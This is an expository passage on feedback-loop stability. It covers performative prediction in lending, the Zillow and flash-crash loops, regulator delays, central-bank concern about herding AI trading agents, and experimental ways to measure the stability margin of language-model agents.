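Qiu and colleagues looked for a loss of variety in a year of real ChatGPT conversations. On moral, political and religious subjects, the variety of users' ideas fell over time with GPT-4 and rose with GPT-3.5. Variety also turned downwards when new versions arrived. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, however, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. These results are weak evidence for a loop through retraining, which the next section discusses.

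Developers can also lower the gain by teaching a model to recognise its own claims when people repeat them back. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests models trained to discount reports that add no new evidence. In each of three rounds, simulated people repeated the model's claim one to three times, with more repetitions when the model was confident and they trusted it. The training reduced the drift in the model's beliefs and its later errors by 65% to 77% for one family of models and 79% to 91% for another. The simulated people followed a fixed formula for trust, so they could not end the conversation, dispute the claim or consult someone else.

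## Institutions in the loop

When a bank uses a model to predict who will default on a loan, the predictions affect who defaults. Applicants the model rates as risky pay a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on the results. The plant here is the population of borrowers, and the signal travels around the loop once per retraining.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

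Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their framework, each model an institution deploys produces its own distribution of data. The institution retrains by fitting a new model to the data the current one produced, deploying it, and repeating. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

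Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit.
- The smoothness β is how much the slope of the loss function, which training minimises, can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which that slope rises for each unit of distance from the minimum.

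Suppose two deployed models are a distance D apart. Their data differ by at most εD, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεD at any point. At the first model's new minimum, its own slope is zero, and the other slope is therefore at most βεD. Since that slope rises by at least γ per unit of distance, the two new minima are at most (εβ/γ)·D apart. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

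εβ/γ < 1.

This is a loop-gain condition. The population multiplies a change in the model by at most ε, training multiplies the resulting change in the data by at most β/γ, and the product has to be below 1, as in the small-gain theorem. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that some problems converge no faster than this bound, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. This result covers only the worst case, and many populations will respond less strongly.

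Perdomo and colleagues also give examples in which retraining never settles because one of the assumptions fails. If the loss is a straight line, γ is zero and the gain of training is infinite. The model then jumps between the two ends of its permitted range, however weakly people respond to it.

### When the next estimate is a + ε times the last

Take a model that consists of one number x, its estimate of an average outcome. Suppose the true average is a when x is zero, and moves by ε for each unit of x. With squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal, and retraining sets the estimate to the average it has just observed:

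x(t+1) = a + ε·x(t).

The stable estimate is a/(1 − ε), the same formula as for a self-reinforcing bias. Each retraining multiplies the estimate's distance from this value by ε. The table starts from x = 10 with a = 10.

| Response ε | First four estimates | Stable estimate | Retrainings to remove 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | 100 | 44 |
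| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | −100 | never |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.3 | 6.7 | 7 |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | 4.5 | never |

The prediction is partly self-fulfilling when ε is positive, as with the bank, and partly self-defeating when ε is negative. For example, a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, and drivers fill it because of the prediction.

The two failures need different remedies. After each deployment, the gap between the outcome and the estimate is a − (1 − ε)·x. Full retraining moves the estimate by the whole gap, as if the outcome would not change in response, so it is the one-number loop with k = 1 and a plant gain of m = 1 − ε. For ε = −1.2, m is 2.2, just above the limit of 2. If the institution moves the estimate only halfway to the new data, k is 0.5 and each retraining removes 90% of the deviation. For ε = 1.1, m is −0.1. The outcome then moves further than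 the estimate does, so the deviation grows with each retraining, and smaller steps only slow that growth.

The institution could also add a penalty on large estimates, which raises γ. With ε = 1.1 and a penalty of 0.25x² added to a loss of half the squared error, the loop gain falls to 0.73 and the estimate settles at 25. The average outcome is then 37.5, so the estimate is stable but stays a third too low.

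### A stable model can be a bad one

Even an accurate stable model may not have the smallest error. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads depends on a visible feature and on the model's prediction. Suppose that for one value of the feature, the chance is 70% without the prediction's influence and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the prediction is above 50%. The stable model predicts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The model with the lowest average squared error predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Overstating the chance lowers the error because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

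Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this second route to low error "steering" rather than learning. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however people respond to the predictions, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a lender could predict defaults in a district very well by charging everyone there a ruinous interest rate.

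The convergence condition can also be much stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using real records of 18,357 people and a formula for how applicants would alter three of the ten features in their applications to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. Only the weakest response tested, ε = 0.01, satisfied the condition. When the lender took one small training step per round instead of retraining fully, no tested value satisfied the corresponding condition, but the model still converged at the lower values.

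### What later work has proved

Several later results concern loop gains near and above 1. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies the case where only part of the data responds to the model. If a fraction α does not respond, the loop gain falls to (1 − α)·εβ/γ. A lender with a loop gain of 1.25 could therefore lower it to 0.75 by drawing 40% of its training data from people its model had not affected.

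Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the number of retrainings needed grows like 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ = εβ/γ. At ρ = 0.99, it takes 459 retrainings to remove 99% of the gap, or 38 years at one a month. They also prove that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This holds even with a quadratic loss and a population that responds linearly. The difficulty comes from having many parameters with limits on their values, since in the one-number case the solution is a/(1 − ε).

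Many institutions break the assumptions in a more basic way, by acting on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin, where schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Students just below it graduate much more often than students just above. A tiny change in the model can move a student across the cutoff, so ε is infinite at that point and a stable model may not exist. In the simplest case, the outcome is 1 if the estimate is at most one half and 0 if it is higher, so with retraining the estimate alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

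Farina and Perdomo propose that the institution choose at random among several models. In the example, it could use an estimate of 0.50 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The average squared error is then 0.255, and no single replacement would have got below 0.25 on the same data, so the institution has almost no reason to retrain. They prove that such a mixture always exists and that common learning methods find one, whatever the population does. One of these methods is to retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the newest. In the one-number loop, this closes 1/t of the gap at round t, which stops the oscillation at ε = −1.2. At ε = 1.1 the estimate still diverges, though a deviation takes hundreds of rounds to double.

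A mixture is stable only in the sense that the institution has no reason to change it. In the threshold example, each person's outcome still depends entirely on which model the institution draws, and a school that decided who gets help this way would need to justify doing so.

Deployments are also infrequent. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, suggest that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. Their newer method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired accuracy, and they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. That is practical for a credit score with ten parameters but not for a language model with billions, whose loss function also lacks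 the convex shape that the proof requires.

The institution must also use limited data to estimate where its loop is heading. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) tests methods for this on partly simulated school records. Leaving out the uncertainty carried over from earlier rounds gave slightly narrower margins of error, which contained the true value less often.

### A measured loop in the housing market

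Measurements of a complete feedback loop are rare. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising to report one part of a loop, the effect of ranking on clicks. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks per view by 0.0048, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average. A ranking system that used those clicks as evidence of quality would reinforce its own choices, but the study did not measure the effect of clicks on later rankings.

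Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, traced influence in both directions between sellers and the Zestimate, the automatic valuation of US homes on the property website Zillow, using homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Sellers and the algorithm may both respond to something the researchers cannot see, such as a new kitchen, so a simple correlation would not show that either influenced the other. Fu and colleagues therefore used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and valuations jumped for reasons unrelated to the homes.

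A 1% higher Zillow valuation raised a home's listing price by 0.733%. For a given listing price, it also raised the final sale price by 0.081%. Zillow then used the new prices to update its valuations of that home and similar ones nearby.

If those valuations followed listing prices one for one, the loop gain would be 0.733, and about a fifth of a one-off error would remain after five rounds. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, errors died out because they shrank each round in this way and because the algorithm averages over several homes, which lets high and low errors cancel. They checked this against the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, which pushed prices up in some postcodes and down in others. The differences faded within a few months.

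This is good evidence that local, temporary errors fade. It is weaker evidence about a lasting error that affects every home, because averaging cannot cancel it. At a gain of 0.733, a lasting 1% bias in all valuations would grow to 3.7%, though buyers' limited response to the valuation should limit the effect on sale prices.

### What economists already knew

Economists had worried about such loops for decades. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can allow for its own effect. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would come true if published. But a forecaster who keeps revising may never reach it, as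 happens when ε = −1.2.

Milton Friedman asked in 1953 when a government that tries to steady the economy makes it less steady. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of national income without the policy, σ₂ that of the policy's effect, and r the correlation between the two. With the policy, the variance of income is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2r·σ₁·σ₂.

The policy reduces the variance only if r is below −σ₂/(2σ₁). If the policy is as large as the disturbance, the correlation must be below −0.5, and a correlation of zero doubles the variance. If the policy is half as large, the correlation must be below −0.25.

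Delay makes it harder to achieve a correlation below −0.5. If income follows a regular cycle and the policy mirrors it perfectly but late, the correlation is below −0.5 only when the delay is less than a sixth of a cycle. In a five-year cycle, officials have less than ten months to notice the problem, agree on a response and wait for it to work. Friedman's calculation takes the policy's effect as given, so it concerns the size of fluctuations and not whether a feedback loop is stable. But it leads to the same conclusion, that policy should act less strongly when it acts late.

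William Brainard reached similar advice in 1967 by a different route, by assuming that the government doesn't know how strongly its policy will work. In the one-number loop, let the plant's gain m vary at random around 1 with standard deviation s. One correction then multiplies the expected squared error by

(1 − k)² + k²s²,

which is smallest at k = 1/(1 + s²). For s = 0.5 the best k is 0.8, and for s = 1 it is 0.5. At s = 1, a full correction achieves nothing on average, while half a correction halves the expected squared error. The random factor in Venkataraman and Seiler's training has the same effect as the k²s² term.

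Caution cannot always stop the error from growing. If the error would grow by 50% at each step without correction and s is 1, the best choice is k = 0.75, and the expected squared error still grows by 12.5% a step.

Robert Lucas raised a deeper problem in 1976. People base decisions on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not survive a change of policy. The standard example is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Essential Scholars (2022) recounts in a chapter on Friedman that he predicted, against nearly everyone else, that a government could not keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. Inflation can draw people into work only when they don't expect it. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together.

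In control terms, the plant's gain depends on the controller. A government that measures m when people do not expect it to act may find that m is close to zero once it acts regularly. Robust control usually assumes that the plant's errors have a limited size whatever the controller does, but Lucas argues that changing the controller can itself produce a large error. Performative prediction partly allows for this, because people may respond to whichever model is in use, but the original framework assumes that the same model always gets the same response. Applicants who have learned that a bank raises its standards every spring would break that assumption. Farina and Perdomo extend their results to responses that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

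### Robust control in economics and its critics

Starting in the late 1990s, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought robust control into macroeconomics. Their policymaker has a nominal model but doesn't trust it, and plans against an imaginary opponent who distorts it in the most damaging way. The opponent faces a penalty that rises with the statistical distance between the distorted model and the nominal one. Hansen and Sargent propose setting the penalty so that the policymaker could not easily use the available data to tell the two models apart, which rules out absurdly pessimistic distortions.

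This approach often recommends stronger action, whereas Brainard recommends weaker action. In the one-number loop, guarding against the worst outside disturbance raised the best k from 0.618 to 1 (the earlier H-infinity example), while uncertainty about m lowers it. Stronger action limits how far a persistent disturbance builds up, but it also increases the damage from an uncertain gain. Whether a "robust" policy is stronger or weaker therefore depends on which of its assumptions a central bank doubts.

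Christopher Sims objected in 2001 that worst-case planning mixes beliefs with preferences, because the model the policymaker plans for depends on which outcomes would hurt most. He preferred to assign probabilities to the rival models. He also warned that a mathematically convenient set of distortions can draw attention away from the uncertainties that matter most. Engineers face this second problem too when they choose an error structure for the structured singular value. Sims's first objection has less force when nobody can defend any particular probabilities, which is common when an institution deploys a new kind of agent.

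### A regulator that sees the past

The plant can also include a regulator that watches many agents and punishes rule-breaking after a delay. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin's paper of May 2026, models this with one equation. Let x be the fraction of agents that break the rules, b their net benefit from doing so, C the penalty, and p the probability of punishment. The regulator sets p from what it saw a time Δ ago:

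x′(t) = x(t)·(1 − x(t))·[b − C·p(x(t−Δ))].

Rule-breaking spreads while it pays and shrinks while it doesn't. The two balance at a fraction x* where the expected penalty C·p equals b. Near that point, a small deviation v obeys

v′(t) = −g·v(t−Δ), with g = C·x*·(1 − x*)·p′(x*),

where p′ is the slope of the regulator's response. The balance is stable if g·Δ is below π/2, the same condition as for a pilot with a reaction delay. The critical delay is therefore π/(2g).

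A regulator with a sharp threshold ignores rule-breaking below a certain level and cracks down above it. Its response curve is steep near the threshold, so p′ and the loop gain are large, and the loop tolerates less delay. The next table uses the paper's example, with b = 2, C = 7 and a threshold at 72% of agents.

| Sharpness of the response | Fraction breaking the rules at balance | Critical delay |
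|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

When the delay exceeds the critical value, rule-breaking and crackdowns alternate in swings of limited size. Agents break the rules when they see little punishment, the punishment arrives after many have already stopped, and the regulator relaxes just as they start again.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network, each choosing among loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. A run counted as a "runaway" if the radical share passed 40% at any point in the second half of the run. When agents reacted only to the latest alarm level, no runs were runaways with no delay, but 80% were with a delay of four steps and 96% with a delay of eight. When agents learned from past punishments, 10% of runs were runaways with no delay and 66% with a delay of twenty steps. There were no runaways when agents ignored the alarm, because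 ignoring it broke the feedback loop. With learning agents and a delay of fifteen steps, a sharper response from the regulator raised the share of runaways from 16% to 64%.

Itkin concludes that reacting to stale signals causes the danger and that learning reduces it. The first claim is well supported within the model, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The learning agents also explored at random and were often unsteady even without a delay, so memory was not the only difference between the groups. When the regulator also learned but still saw the same late signal, some runaways appeared to become milder oscillations, although the difference could be chance.

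These results come from a model, and Itkin has no field data. The delays are in the model's own units, so nobody can convert them into days for a real regulator. The runaway rates also depend on the cutoff. For the reactive agents at a delay of twenty steps, the rate is 100% with a cutoff of a 30% radical share and 64% with a cutoff of 50%. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because a steeper response to an old signal raises the loop gain in any such system.

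### The flash crash of 2010

Markets can complete such a loop in seconds. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the steepest fall to a mutual fund company. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, the company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

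High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

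A rough calculation shows how the program's sales could trigger more sales. If other traders resell each contract h times within the minute, each contract the program sells adds 1 + h contracts to volume, and the loop gain is 0.09 × (1 + h). With no reselling, the gain is a harmless 0.09. With nine resales it is 0.9, and volume settles at ten times its original level. With just over ten, the gain reaches 1 and nothing in the rule limits the sales. The program's designers presumably assumed that high volume meant many willing buyers, which is true in an ordinary market, but the error in that nominal model grew as the program sold more.

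At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. The pause interrupted the feedback loop long enough for people and programs to reassess their orders.

People still dispute how much the large sale contributed to the fall. The exchange's operator argued that the sale was too small a part of the day's volume to explain it. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day that he did not mean to complete, and he later pleaded guilty. Several causes probably acted together, and nobody can test what would have happened without one of them.

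### Trading agents that react alike

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Financial authorities now worry that AI agents, which choose their own trades, could all choose the same ones, perhaps because they rely on similar models and data. If 100 agents make errors of equal size, the total is typically 10 times one agent's error when the errors are independent, but 100 times when they are identical. The agents' responses to prices add up in the same way to determine the loop gain. If half the agents buy as prices fall and half sell, their effects cancel, but if all of them sell, each fall causes more sales.

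The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that wider use of AI in markets could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee expects the risks from AI to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced systems, and asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

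In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations. Its tests of trading agents would focus on herding that could make a selloff worse. Such simulations can reveal a high loop gain before a real crisis does, provided the simulated agents resemble the ones firms will use.

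Breeden returned to the subject in a speech in Sintra, Portugal, in June. The Next Web (2026) reports her view that regulators may need more sophisticated frameworks to monitor and contain the risks. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the Bank is researching "kill switches" for agents that could destabilise markets by acting identically.

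A kill switch opens the feedback loop, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010, but that pause stopped every trader at once. Switching off only the AI agents would also remove any buyers among them. If those agents had been supplying most of the bids, prices could fall faster after the switch than before it. A regulator would therefore need to know whether the agents were buying or selling before using the switch.

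## Measuring the margin of a working agent

Engineers calculate a stability margin from equations for the plant and the controller. Nobody has such equations for a language-model agent and the people and software around it. But an operator can estimate the margin experimentally by making the feedback slightly worse and checking whether deviations still die out.

### The procedure, on an invented example

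In an invented shop, an agent orders each day's expected sales plus 0.4 times the shortfall in a stock report that is two days old. If e is the true shortfall, then

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.4·e(t−2).

The operator doesn't know this equation and sees only stock levels, reports and orders.

The operator starts by identifying the feedback loop and the signal that travels around it. Here the signal is the stock shortfall, which passes from the shelf to the report, then to the order and back to the shelf. The operator has to find every path the signal takes. If the agent can also read the till records, delaying the report delays only part of the feedback, and the test will overstate the margin. The test has to run in the real shop or in a simulation that responds to the agent's orders, because the stock levels in a replayed log don't change when the agent orders something new.

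The operator then chooses a measure of deviation, here the number of units short. It is best to decide before the test what counts as the deviation dying out, for example smaller swings in the second month than in the first.

Next, the operator puts a small program between the report and the agent. The program can multiply the reported shortfall, delay it by extra days, or add errors to it. The operator first takes ten units off the shelf while the program changes nothing, and watches the stock recover. The operator then repeats the trial at stronger settings until the swings stop shrinking.

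| Change to the report | Size of the swings, per day |
|---|---|
| None | shrinks by 12% |
| Shortfall multiplied by 1.25 | shrinks by 6% |
| Shortfall multiplied by 1.5 | shrinks by 0.9% |
| Shortfall multiplied by 1.6 | grows by 1.0% |
| One extra day of delay | shrinks by 2.2% |
| Two extra days of delay | grows by 2.3% |
| Multiplied by 1.2, with one extra day | grows by 1.6% |

These results agree with the formula for late corrections. With a delay of two steps, the limit on k is 0.618. The loop uses k = 0.4, so its gain margin is 0.618/0.4, or about 1.5. The limit falls to 0.445 at three steps and 0.347 at four, so the loop stays stable at a delay of three days and becomes unstable at four.

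The loop tolerates a 20% overstatement or an extra day of delay, but not both, as the last row shows. The operator therefore has to repeat the test with several changes at once.

The operator can estimate the limit without pushing a real shop into instability. A straight line through the first two rows predicts that the swings will stop shrinking at a factor of about 1.50, close to the true 1.55. Such a prediction can be wrong in either direction, so it needs a safety allowance. Trials also have to be long enough to reveal slow growth. At a delay of four days, the swings take a month to double, so a two-week trial could easily miss the growth.

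### The delay-margin test of 2019

In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) used this procedure on a physical Furuta pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. They estimated the gain margin by multiplying the controller's action by a constant, and the delay margin by feeding the controller old measurements.

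They searched for the largest tolerable delay by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, which takes about four rounds of trials for 16 possible delays. A delay counted as tolerable if, in five runs of five seconds each, the pendulum stayed within 4 degrees of upright and the arm within 8 degrees of its target throughout the last second of each run.

Turchetta and colleagues then used the estimates to choose controllers. They trained five controllers in simulation with each of three methods and tried each controller five times on the real pendulum. Controllers chosen only for performance failed in 80% of runs. Those also chosen for a large delay margin failed in 32%, and those also chosen for a large gain margin, meaning tolerance of a weakened action, never failed. With 2 grams added to the pendulum, the failure rates were 100%, 84% and zero. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the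 gain margin worked better because its estimates were less noisy.

The test has no guaranteed limit on its error, and some controllers that had looked stable failed in longer simulations. Five passes are also weak evidence, as they were for the controllers that coding agents wrote. An operator who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail needs 59 passes in a row.

The halving search also assumes that more delay always brings a stable loop closer to instability. An agent may handle an obviously old report better than a slightly old one, so an operator should test the whole range of delays. The method otherwise carries over well to agents, since it works wherever one can define success and failure, as Turchetta and colleagues note.

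### Bounds from calibration data

A second approach measures how wrong the nominal model is and then calculates how much error the loop can tolerate. Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) do this for robots that follow a path in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*. They keep some recorded runs, called calibration runs, out of the data used to fit the model. For each calibration run, they find the largest gap between the robot's actual motion and the model's prediction. They then choose a value Q so that the largest gap in a new run exceeds Q with probability at most ε.

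With 19 calibration runs and ε = 5%, Q is the largest of the 19 gaps. With fewer runs, the method gives no finite bound at that level. A finite bound at ε = 1% requires at least 99 runs.

Q then gives a bound on the distance from the intended path. In the one-number loop with k = 0.4 and no delay, 60% of each error remains after a step. If the model is never wrong by more than Q, the error eventually stays within Q/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5Q. Cho and colleagues state a comparable result for nonlinear robots, using the rate at which nearby runs converge. As printed, their formula divides the square root of the summed squared errors by the number of steps. For any bounded error, that ratio tends to zero as the number of steps grows, so the formula needs correcting before use.

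The calibration runs must also be exchangeable with the new run, which roughly means all the runs come from the same conditions. This is hard to meet in a feedback loop, because a new controller takes the plant to new states.

A fixed Q treats model error as an outside disturbance, so it cannot reveal a gain error, which grows with the signal. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) measure that growth for a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. They sample many positions around each training point and find the largest change in estimation error per unit of distance, the slope S. If G is the gain from estimation errors to the vehicle's movements, the small-gain theorem requires S·G to be below 1. The vehicle must also stay close enough to the training data for S to remain valid.

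For the invented shop, G is about 2.4, so the loop is safe if the error in the reported shortfall never exceeds 42% of the true shortfall. This limit is lower than the 55% overstatement allowed in the direct test because it also covers errors that vary from day to day in the most damaging way. An operator who compared reports with hand counts and never found a discrepancy above 30% would have some evidence of a margin.

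In simulations by Dean and colleagues, ordinary LQG controllers moved the vehicle away from the training data until the position estimates failed. Controllers that met the slope condition kept it close to the data. The sampling becomes impractical with many variables, since ten points per variable means 100 samples for two variables and a million for six.

### Tests of language-model agents in 2026

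*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests disturbing an agent's surroundings by making tools fail, changing the format of data, and rewording instructions. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) simultaneously varied the wording of requests and the rate of tool faults such as timeouts and incomplete replies. The agents booked meetings and flights, handled support tickets and placed orders. Gupta judged success by the final state of the records, so an agent could phrase its answers in any way.

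This produces a surface of success rates, and Gupta defines a critical threshold as the point where success falls below an acceptable level. This threshold is close to a margin for two simultaneous changes. But the experiment used only three levels of rewording and two of faults, too few to locate the threshold. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% at the strongest rewording tested. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are now old.

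*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of newer models, disturbed one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. Each disturbance removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors. Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, both undisturbed and under each of the 12 kinds of disturbance. On average, the models lost 21.8% of their score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional work such as banking and law, and 26.4% on Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications.

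Scores on undisturbed tasks did not reveal these losses. An operator choosing between two DeepSeek models by their undisturbed scores on APEX-Agents would have picked the far more fragile one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0 without disturbances and 47.0 with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 84.0 and 80.3.

The size of an edit was also a poor guide to the damage. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. The false description caused no error message, so the model had no sign that anything was wrong. Each group had only 19 trials, and the tasks differed between groups, so the exact difference is uncertain.

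Xu and colleagues applied each disturbance at one strength and never combined them. Their figures measure lost performance and not a distance to instability.

Delay has received less attention. In the revised paper *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) found that language-model agents overshot when a program fed them late corrections, but the program imposed the correction rule. A separate simulation without language models is a better example of how to search for a limit. Itkin raised the verifier's strength in 40 steps, from 0.35 to 1.65 times the limit predicted by a linear formula. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting swings first appeared at 1.017 times the limit, the first setting above it. The formula predicted the onset to within one step, even though the loop was not linear, because the size of each correction levelled off for large errors.

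None of these experiments weakened a language-model agent's own feedback step by step until the loop failed, so they didn't measure such an agent's margin.

### Measuring deviations in text

A shortfall is a number, but the distance between two paragraphs has no natural measure. For example, *AgentLoop* (2026) describes software for deciding when an agent should stop working. The software compares successive states partly by the words they share, so it counts a paraphrase as a change and may allow an unnecessary round.

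Measuring a model's next-word probabilities avoids depending on how the final text is worded. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) tracks how these probabilities change while a model reasons. But a large change may mean that the model is correcting a mistake or making one, so the size of the change is not enough by itself to measure deviation.

It is usually better to measure consequences, as Gupta did with the final records. For an agent that reviews answers, the operator can use Reitich's rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones. Suppose 90% of answers start out right, and a review corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 1% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it corrects 30 and spoils 9. The spoiling rate could therefore rise by a factor of about 3.3, to about 3.3%, before reviews did more harm than good. This margin measures usefulness rather than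 stability, but the operator can calculate it from ordinary right-or-wrong records.

Counts of successes and failures can hide a slow drift until it turns a success into a failure. Where possible, an operator should also record a number that changes gradually, such as the amount of a refund or the length of a backlog. Nobody can measure the margin of a conversation that has no checkable consequence.

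The disturbance is less of a problem. Delay tests carry over to text more easily than gain tests do, because an operator can delay any message but can't multiply a paragraph by 1.5. The operator can also raise the fraction of messages that contain an error.

### Nonlinear and random agents

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) argues that control theory cannot transfer directly to AI, because its methods rely on explicit equations and its idea of stability was made for dynamic systems. The paper calls for new general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity that engineers can adapt to each kind of AI system.

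The experimental test doesn't need equations, but it has to allow for nonlinearity. A linear loop has the same margin for small and large deviations, whereas an agent may correct a shortfall of 10 units sensibly and overreact to one of 100. The operator therefore has to repeat the test with deviations of different sizes and report the margin for each. The margin can also depend on whether the program exaggerates the reports the agent reads or the orders it places. In a linear loop with one signal, both have the same effect. But an agent may ignore a report that looks implausible, while it can't ignore a supplier who sends too much.

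Randomness makes "dying out" ambiguous. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation by either 0.5 or 1.4, with equal probability. In a typical run the deviation shrinks by about 16% a step, but the average squared deviation grows by 10.5% a step because the deviation becomes very large in a few runs. An operator who cares only about typical runs would therefore call this loop stable, while one who must avoid rare disasters would not. Repeated runs can estimate either quantity, but the average squared deviation takes many more runs to estimate because rare runs dominate it.

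### Missed worst cases and excessive caution

Random trials seldom find the worst combination of errors. Dean and colleagues warn that the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling data, does not generally give reliable estimates of a maximum. They add that a related measure of extreme losses needs billions of samples to guarantee 99.999% reliability.

Averaging the trial results can also hide a problem. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes average success over several disturbances from the share of tasks that succeed under all of them. If ten disturbances each spoil a different 5% of tasks, average success is 95%, but only half the tasks succeed under all ten. The second figure is closer to a robust guarantee, though it still covers only the disturbances tested.

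A deliberate search is better at finding failures than random trials. The operator can start from the most damaging combination found so far and vary it, as the trained attackers did against Go programs. Each failure proves that the margin is no larger than the disturbance that caused it, but the margin may still be small if the search finds nothing.

Calculated bounds have the opposite weakness, because they may rule out a loop that would work well. Dean and colleagues show that this caution is sometimes necessary. For a simple moving object under an LQG controller, they construct a sensor error whose slope is exactly at the limit and which stops the object from settling at its target. Any looser limit based on the slope alone would be unsafe in that case. Eslami and Yu, by contrast, call their own stability budget conservative and leave a tighter condition for later work.

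The calculation and the experiment work best together. In the shop, the calculation guarantees stability for errors up to 42%, and the experiment finds a failure at 60%. If the operator expects errors of 20%, the guarantee covers them. If the operator expects 50%, which falls between the two results, they need to learn what form the errors take or make the agent's corrections weaker.

### Agents that notice the problem

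A capable agent, unlike a motor, might notice that its loop is oscillating. If the shop's agent saw the swings and halved k to 0.2, the loop would tolerate a delay of seven days instead of three. If it instead decided that weak corrections were causing the swings and raised k to 0.65, the loop would become unstable even at the original two-day delay.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. The three most capable models that Xu and colleagues tested lost, on average, less than half as much as the other seven. Across all ten models, though, the relation between capability and loss was weak and not statistically significant. The two DeepSeek models were one point apart on a general index of capability, but one lost more than ten times as much as the other on APEX-Agents.

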